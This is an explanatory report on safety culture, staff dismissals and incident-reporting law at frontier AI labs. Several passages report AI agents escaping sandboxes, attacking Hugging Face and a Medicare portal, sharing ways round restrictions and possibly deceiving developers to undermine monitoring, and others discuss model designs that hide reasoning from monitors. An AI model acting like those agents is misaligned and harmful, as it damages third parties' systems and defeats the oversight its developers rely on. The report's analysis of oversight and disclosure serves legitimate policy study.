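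California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found. This reply is fair about misbehaving models but doesn't address the charge that OpenAI hurried. No court has tested either side's claims.

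### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026, David Robinson explained in an essay for *The Atlantic* why he had just resigned from OpenAI. In his three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He was therefore well placed to notice if launches left too little time for careful work.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks is needed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He blames confidence more than money. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing people who have succeeded through extreme confidence and assume they can solve problems as they arise. If he is right, changing how OpenAI pays people would solve only part of the problem,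 because its staff would still expect to repair any damage later.

Robinson first proposes that labs borrow from industries that already handle dangerous technology. Nuclear plants and airports use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't lead to disaster. In a passage reproduced by Mowshowitz, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

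The attack on Hugging Face supports this proposal, because a second layer of protection, such as the monitoring software that was missing, might well have stopped the agents. But Boeing had decades of experience with layered protection and still built an aircraft in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS. Hiring safety engineers from other industries would help only if managers let them delay a launch.

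The second proposal is to wait for new science before building much more capable systems. In an interview with the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein, Robinson said that alignment, the problem of making models act as people intend, is difficult because nobody yet knows how to do it, not because labs lack resources or effort. That limits what better rewards could achieve. A lab that rewarded care generously would probably monitor and contain its models better, but it might still be unable to make them trustworthy. Mowshowitz thinks even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for AI that surpasses people.

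OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had done both by then, although its two training pauses followed incidents. OpenAI didn't say in its reply whether the teams had enough time between launches.

Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, was more receptive. He called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and agreed that professional safety engineering wasn't well enough established in AI. He also vouched for Robinson as a sober colleague who hadn't arrived with fixed opinions about human extinction. His agreement is good evidence because he had nothing obvious to gain by publicly siding with a critic of his employer.

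According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a change in attitude, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. If so, moving fast also leaves staff less time to argue for slowing down.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad plans. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged companies to keep the chain of thought readable.

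The fullest account of the dismissals is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer but write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that companies avoid them. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI chat channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt before he shared a version with Greenblatt that left out company secrets.

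On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report confused. Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating a leak. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

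Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny ever sharing any with outsiders. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models' reasoning; main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face inquiry | How he communicated with METR, and use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
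| Balesni | Testing models for misalignment | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | OpenAI had approved his contact with Greenblatt |
| Wang | Co-leading the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

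Korbak and Balesni add that OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages, which Korbak considers basic good security. None of the three received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reprints OpenAI's statement of 9 October in full. The company said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It denied firing them for raising concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the company hadn't approved Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said that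 Wang's access to the email wasn't itself the problem.

The three researchers suspect another motive. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said they had put safety above OpenAI's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, found the reported reasons weak and thought it suspicious that each of the three people heard a different one in simultaneous meetings. The timing proves little, since a company investigating a leak would want to see its suspects before they could talk to each other. The reasons would also differ if the investigation had found different violations. OpenAI's refusal to confirm any of the reasons is harder to explain, because it leaves the three unable to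 answer the real charge.

OpenAI had also tolerated their criticism for some time. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a post Korbak wrote while still employed there, saying that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10%. OpenAI may therefore have objected less to their public criticism than to their contact with outsiders, which put its secrets at risk as well as its reputation.

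An earlier case is also disputed. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and he says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. Unlike the three, he says OpenAI told him exactly which action led to his dismissal.

Even a real violation wouldn't prove the dismissal was fair, because a company can enforce a rule only against its critics. The test is whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less outspoken employee for the same conduct. The public doesn't know what the conduct was, whether a written rule clearly forbade it, or what happened to the other employees investigators questioned. An independent reviewer could compare these cases without publishing private details or trade secrets.

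### Open discussion before and after

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that before October they could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. Korbak's experience with METR supports this. He had complained internally that METR would get too little access for its Hugging Face inquiry, and OpenAI still appointed him to work with METR. The inquiry remained limited, so he didn't get everything he wanted, but the complaint doesn't seem to have harmed him at the time.

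The researchers who wrote the letter believe their dismissal changed this. They wrote that conduct considered normal a month earlier could now get people fired, which left everyone "guessing where the line is". Korbak later said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang feared that staff would be too scared to tell auditors what was really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

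These reports come from people in a dispute with the company and describe the fears of unnamed colleagues. But staff could become more cautious even if OpenAI's reasons were good, because an engineer who doesn't know what the three did can't be sure of avoiding it. The letter doesn't dispute that labs need secrets, but it asks OpenAI to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, to let in the outside auditors it had promised, and to keep its models' reasoning readable.

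A research leader told OpenAI's staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. This was easy to say, and Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said it whether or not it meant it. Written rules protecting specific contacts with auditors would be stronger evidence, because they would make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss anyone for those contacts.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it can also keep out a true warning that only staff can give.

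The House Democrats asked Altman to promise that OpenAI wouldn't fire staff for sharing safety information, and to say whether it had fired others for raising concerns or talking to oversight bodies. Any lab would find it hard to make that promise without exceptions, because the same information may be both a safety warning and a valuable secret, as the design of Astra appears to be.

### Promises about openness

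In September, Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the full access of an employee. The November agreements give them only some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and discussions with staff. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies made with President Trump, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. It calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still grant full access.

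Anthropic came closer to keeping its own promise. In October, it announced that METR staff would receive "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. It also told employees that they should share information with METR, except for some categories such as model designs. Anthropic's engineers therefore know roughly what they can tell METR, which is what the three researchers wanted OpenAI to make clear to its staff. Both companies protect their model designs most closely, but the researchers feared that a change in design would make models impossible to monitor.

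Anthropic's conduct in Washington fits its public position less well. It has long asked for regulation, but Wiblin reports that it privately circulated a draft federal law that would stop states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or report incidents. The draft doesn't prove that Anthropic opposes reporting, since a single federal duty could be simpler than several state laws. But the secrecy gave staff and outsiders little chance to object. After public criticism, the company said it would rewrite the part on state powers, and Dario Amodei conceded that it could have handled the matter better.

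Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with working hard on its safety culture, and says the technical staff he talks to show a greater sense of responsibility than people at other labs. He has also met others at the company who assume they will muddle through because they run things better than their rivals. These are only his impressions of people he knows, but they fit Edmondson's finding that attitudes can differ between groups in the same organisation.

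OpenAI's leaders have reversed course before, notably over the exit agreements in 2024. As with Anthropic's draft law, they did so after outsiders had learned of their position. Wiblin argues that such pressure works because companies depend on researchers who want to think well of their employer. If so, a shortage of skilled staff gives researchers some power over leaders, but the three dismissals show that OpenAI was willing to lose people whose skills it valued.

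### Earlier departures and open letters

OpenAI's staff had complained about its priorities long before the incidents of 2026. Jan Leike, who led its work on aligning future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

The next month, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Right to Warn". Five former OpenAI researchers signed by name, as did one current and one former Google DeepMind researcher. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals. According to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024), the signatories wanted companies to reveal more about the risks of their models and to stop using broad confidentiality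 agreements that silence critics. At the time, labs had only weak duties to share such information with governments and none to share it with the public. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety.

By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI employees who had worked on AGI safety remained, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign his exit agreement, said those who left hadn't coordinated their departures and that people were individually "giving up". Losing nearly half of them is hard to dismiss as normal turnover, but the count doesn't show how many left over safety and how many for better offers.

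Some people left on good terms. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Miles Brundage, who resigned that autumn, called OpenAI an exciting place to work and said he was pleased that it was investing more in safety culture. His later criticism of the company was much sharper. OpenAI may have become less careful over those two years, or Brundage may have learned more from the incidents or felt freer to voice criticisms he had left out of the letter.

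Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, also resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't say which actions.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had far more influence. He told the *Journal* that METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face had been a turning point. Days after the report appeared, he resigned and warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Amodei and Altman endorsed slower development soon afterwards.

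Coxon warned that the technology is dangerous, which a person can believe without thinking that Anthropic tests carelessly or hides incidents. His warning is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's rewards. His case does show that disclosure at one company can affect people at others, because OpenAI's decision to let METR in helped persuade Coxon, a researcher at its main rival, to speak out.

### Who speaks, and about which labs

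People who leave over safety are likely to be more worried than those who stay, and their public statements attract more attention than a contented employee's would. Those who stay have reasons to be positive, including valuable shares, loyalty to colleagues and a wish to keep their jobs. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so averaging the two groups' views wouldn't give a fair picture. The most useful statements are those that go against the speaker's apparent interest, such as Achiam's agreement with Robinson and the three researchers' praise for the company that had just dismissed them.

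Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, gives a more mixed picture in *Reflections on OpenAI* (calv.info). The company grew from just over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 while he was there, which disrupted everything from hiring to shipping products. Some teams sprinted constantly, while others kept a steadier pace. French-Owen also wrote that OpenAI did more safety work than its critics assumed but published little of it, and that it should publish more.

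French-Owen's account doesn't refute Robinson's, because he left more than a year earlier, when models were less capable, and he built products rather than writing safety reports. But his account is a reason not to judge the whole company by one team. If most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished, outsiders would also underestimate how much care the company took. Unpublished work is hard to check, though, and other labs can't learn from it.

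*Pacing the Frontier* provides the best available count of staff who share the critics' concerns. The fired researchers said that 394 OpenAI employees signed it. If the company had at least the 3,000 employees French-Owen mentions, at most about 13% of them signed. Wang guessed that the roughly 1,400 signatories across all companies made up 8 to 10% of frontier lab staff.

These percentages can't replace a survey. An employee might agree with the petition but fear signing it, or sign because a respected colleague did. The petition was also about the pace of AI development in general, not whether the signatories' own teams had enough time for tests or could safely report an incident. An outside organisation could survey a random sample of staff at every lab anonymously on these questions and publish how many replied.

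Such a survey would be most useful at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because the best-known public testimony comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two Google DeepMind researchers who signed the 2024 letter supported a general demand, and some of the resignations reported in early 2026 were at xAI. Neither fact is evidence of how these labs treat an engineer who finds a strange log entry.

The imbalance probably makes OpenAI look worse than it is compared with other labs. Openness can make problems more visible, as with the error counts in Edmondson's hospital units, and a lab that tolerates criticism will have more public critics. Staff who say nothing may be satisfied, afraid or convinced that speaking up would change nothing. If fear spreads at OpenAI after the dismissals, the company could have fewer public critics without having changed its practices.

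## What happens when reporting is required by law

A legal duty to report matters most when executives would rather keep quiet and staff are afraid to speak. The duties that cover frontier labs are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The best evidence comes from older laws on stolen personal data, a stock market rule on cyberattacks and a reporting system for pilots.

### Laws on stolen personal data

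In 2002, California passed the first American law that made companies tell customers when someone had got hold of their personal data. By 2018, every state had such a law. Lawmakers hoped customers would protect themselves, for example by blocking their bank cards, and that companies would improve their security to avoid embarrassment. Because states passed their laws in different years, researchers can compare those that had a law with those that didn't yet.

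Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They found that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. A working version of the study put the figure at 5.7%, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reports that an early draft, with data to 2007, found only 2%. The estimated effect therefore depends a good deal on the years and the method.

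Even a 6.1% fall may be a respectable result, because the study counted all reported identity theft, and company breaches cause at most 35% of known cases. The fall would equal about 17% of the cases a breach law could prevent.

Stricter laws did no better than mild ones in that study, but it grouped several kinds of strictness together. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examined them separately, comparing each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft reports had previously followed the same path.

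| What the law requires or allows | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Telling affected customers (the basic law) | −5.6% |
| Also telling a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Also telling credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Reporting within a fixed time | −9.3% |
| Lawsuits by customers | −3.4% |
| Reporting stolen encrypted data if the thief can unlock it | −11.5% |
| Reporting even when the company judges the risk to be low | +4.9% |

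The results on regulators, deadlines and low-risk cases are the most relevant to AI. Notifying a regulator seems to help, perhaps because regulators have more time and expertise than a customer who receives a letter. The result for deadlines is less certain, because the comparison states matched the adopting states much less closely for deadlines than for any other provision. Most of those deadlines were also 45 to 90 days, far longer than the ones AI labs face.

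The increase for low-risk cases is a reason not to require reporting of everything, though its cause is unclear. People who receive many harmless notices may start to ignore them. More notices could also have prompted more victims to complain, but Kesari finds little evidence of that.

In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found that neither the number nor the size of breaches fell after states passed notification laws. More complete reporting may have hidden a real fall, which is why Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches. But Greenwood and Vaaler also found no lasting fall in the misuse of stolen data, which is harder to explain by a change in reporting.

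*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) tracked the web server software of 213,810 companies. Companies running older versions were more likely to suffer a breach. After California required companies to disclose data breaches, those based there used software about ten days newer than they otherwise would have, and the 1,000 most popular websites used software about a month newer. The true effect may be larger, because the law also covered companies elsewhere that had Californian customers, and the study counted those as unaffected. The results suggest that a duty to disclose makes companies somewhat more careful.

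The effect may be small because customers rarely punish a breach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) studied Home Depot, the American hardware chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. It compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main rival, within three miles with 114 that didn't. The stores near a Lowe's didn't lose more business than the others in the 11 weeks after the disclosure, as they should have if customers had wanted to punish Home Depot.

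The sales figures are too noisy to rule out a drop of 15%. Store visit counts are more precise and make a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. Angry customers may also have kept shopping there but paid in cash, which the bank's debit card records would miss. A frontier lab's customers are often companies that entrust it with their own data, so they could react more strongly than a store's shoppers.

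### Four days from when?

Since 18 December 2023, companies listed on American stock markets have had to report important cyberattacks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, which publishes the reports. A company must report within four business days of deciding that an incident is "material", meaning important to investors, according to *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but if that takes three weeks, a report on the twenty-fifth day after discovery can still be on time.

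In the first 100 days, 11 companies reported an attack under the new heading, according to Debevoise (2024), another law firm. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed a new incident since April 2024, 26 of which filed under the general heading for other events. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026), which used software to sort a larger collection of filings by content, found that about two thirds of the filings on cyber incidents after the rule took effect didn't use the new heading.

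Some of these companies were probably being usefully cautious in telling investors about an attack before they knew whether it was material. SEC staff had encouraged companies in May 2024 to use the general heading in such cases. These counts don't show how many of the incidents would have stayed secret without the rule, or whether companies now report sooner. Greenberg Traurig notes that follow-up reports often don't make clear when a company learned the new facts.

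Google's parent company and Meta must follow this rule, as Anthropic has had to since its listing. The rule would rarely force them to publish an incident like those of 2026. It covers dangers to the company's own systems and data, so an agent's break-in at another firm may not count. A small break-in would also hardly matter to Google's investors.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ground on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

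The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a reporting programme for near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. In this Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing anything, and issues alerts about the dangers it finds. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for unintentionally breaking a rule. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

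The system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives several thousand. That is good evidence that people report more when they are protected, though air traffic also grew. It isn't evidence that the system made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades and there is no comparable country without such a system. The reports also don't show how common each problem is. Pilots have the most reason to report when they fear a penalty, so their own rule violations probably appear more often than problems such as a confusing instrument.

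AI has no equivalent of NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, and copying it would be hard. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but readers could trace a report about an escaped agent to one of a handful of labs even with names removed. Protecting the individual engineer from punishment would be easier than hiding the company's identity.

### The duties on AI labs

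Three American states have passed laws that require frontier labs to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reporting, and its code of practice sets out how a company can comply.

| | California, SB 53 | EU code of practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | "Serious incident", including a serious cybersecurity breach | "Critical safety incident" |
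| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | From awareness: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
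| Start | January 2026 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the public learns | Anonymous yearly totals, from 2027 | Nothing automatically | A yearly report from the new office |

Illinois's SB 315 has the same trigger as the other two state laws, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* by Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group.

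A $1 million Californian fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a fine of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. The Californian fine would mainly hurt a lab's reputation, and only if the public heard about it.

None of these duties requires a lab to tell the victim or to publish anything about a particular case. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's older data breach law, which requires notifying the people affected. An OpenAI agent broke into Services Australia's Medicare portal, and a lab could have fully complied with SB 53 and still left the agency as uninformed as it was.

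As Arnold and Llerena observe, the state laws also require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. Officials would have to rely on the lab to volunteer other details, such as how hard it was for an agent to escape or whether the lab had seen earlier warnings.

### Two incidents that may not count

The state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The attack on Hugging Face and the German wiki injured nobody, so only the fourth kind, which covers models that deceive their developer, could apply, and only if all of its conditions are met.

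| Condition | Attack on Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring | Disputable. The agents got around their restrictions, but may simply have used every means they found | Disputable. The agents shared ways around restrictions, but on a site anyone could read |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke it | Probably. The test measured hacking skill and wasn't designed to provoke deception | Yes. The agents were doing ordinary web searches |
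| It showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Hard to show | Harder still |

Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest for the attack on Hugging Face to meet. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the attack did far less harm than that. But one could reasonably argue that it met the condition, because the law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did both on a small scale. A court might find that this showed a higher risk, but a company's lawyers could conclude in equally good faith that it didn't.

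The fourth type of incident covered by California's law, which involves deception, requires no harm. The law excludes only tests meant to provoke that deception. KQED slightly overstated the law's limits when it reported that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The EU code fits the attack on Hugging Face better, because its category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks that involve the model. It is unclear whether this attack was serious enough to qualify. The five-day limit would have made no difference to the public, since OpenAI announced its role within a day of discovering it.

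It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had to report the German wiki. The case falls into the gap in the code that The Next Web pointed out, and the owner of a nearly abandoned website could hardly claim serious damage to property. OpenAI did report the wiki to the European Commission, but this doesn't show that the report was required, because companies can report more than they have to.

Arnold and Llerena see a deeper flaw in the state definition. Someone usually has to investigate an incident to find out whether a model deceived its developer or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. If the law requires a report only when one of these has happened, the lab decides alone, when it has the least information, whether anyone else can investigate.

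### The dispute over stricter duties

The main argument for a broader reporting duty is that it would give earlier warning. If OpenAI knew about the wiki by 22 June, as Mowshowitz believes, a 15-day deadline that covered the case would have required a report to California by 7 July, four days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. A 72-hour deadline would have required one by 25 June.

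A report might still have made no difference, because the Californian office that would have received it coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes. Its staff would have had to understand within days what OpenAI's own security team had not understood. Early reports are useful only if they reach people who can assess them, so Arnold and Llerena want states to share them with the federal government and allied countries. They also criticise some state laws for limiting what agencies can share from labs' assessments of their internal models.

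Requiring every company to report would also treat them more equally. Arnold and Llerena note that labs that publish voluntarily attract more questions than those that keep quiet. If all four labs whose models broke out of Irregular's tests had been required to report by the same date, Google would have gained nothing by waiting.

Mandatory reporting also risks producing too many reports. OpenAI's monitoring found signs of misaligned behaviour in about one in fifty of the summaries it checked while training GPT-5.6 Sol. A law that covered every misalignment finding could overwhelm a small office with harmless cases, and Kesari's result for low-risk breaches suggests that reporting such cases can do harm as well as waste time. Arnold and Llerena would accept reports on a wider range of incidents but require less detail about most of them. They suggest periodic reports for ordinary cases, a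 quick notice for urgent ones and a full account once the lab has dealt with the problem. They also want regulators to be able to adjust the list of reportable incidents as they learn which events matter.

Lawyers may respond to a stricter reporting duty by advising companies to disclose less. Debevoise advised listed companies to be careful about disclosing in the early stages of an attack, when the facts are still uncertain. Pilots report freely partly because reporting protects them. A similar rule could exempt a lab from the regulator's fine if it reported an incident promptly, while still letting victims sue. The rule would have to exclude reckless conduct, or a lab could avoid the fine for any accident just by reporting it quickly.

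A stricter duty could also lead labs to search less for incidents, as the disclosure models predict, because the Californian and European deadlines start only when a lab discovers one. No law required Anthropic to search its old transcripts, and the search brought it mostly bad publicity. California does require large developers to submit regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty depends on an assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has a reason to assess less thoroughly or not at all.

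The governor vetoed an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and legislators softened his second, SB 53, after the industry resisted it. Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 a strong law. He had worked with the governor on a bill that would be meaningful and that the governor would sign. Wiener added that the work isn't finished, because AI keeps changing.

### Protection for staff who report

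Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law. That helps little when a lab does something dangerous but legal, as the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter argued.

SB 53 partly closes this gap. It forbids labs to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large labs must also offer an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices a strange log entry may not qualify.

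The law's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues who can act on the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside research groups. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October. The law could protect one of them, Korbak, for his internal warnings about monitoring, if he reasonably believed that the danger was catastrophic. It would be much less help to another, Balesni, who says OpenAI objected to his contacts with outside safety groups.

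If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. Nobody outside OpenAI can answer a similar question about the three researchers, but a court could make the company produce its evidence.

Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered people who report violations of the AI Act. They can even cover people who go public, for example when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide who report serious dangers to federal officials or inside the company. It would also stop employers from using contracts to waive those rights.

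### Federal bills and state laws

Congress could also remove the state duties. A budget bill in 2025 included a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override them. His order can't repeal a state law by itself.

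The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would also override the state reporting duties. Wiblin says it would cancel most of what California, New York and Illinois have passed. Anthropic later offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency shutdown switches, but according to Wiblin, those concessions don't extend to incident reports.

The draft would let the federal government stop dangerous training, but only if it convinced a court in Washington that the risk was imminent and explained specifically how the model might cause a catastrophe. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Officials could hardly meet that standard without knowing in detail what had already gone wrong inside the lab. If the state reports ended and no federal reporting requirement replaced them, the new power would be harder to use.

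There are good reasons to prefer one national reporting duty to separate state ones. Labs would have a single deadline and definition to follow, and Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that states often lack the expertise and resources to deal with national security threats. Greenwood and Vaaler suspect that inconsistent state standards helped make the laws on stolen data ineffective, and think a federal law might work better.

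Kesari draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The more effective provisions, such as a requirement to notify a regulator, came from states that went beyond the basic model, so a federal law that only copied that model would probably add nothing. His study was possible only because the states had tried different rules.
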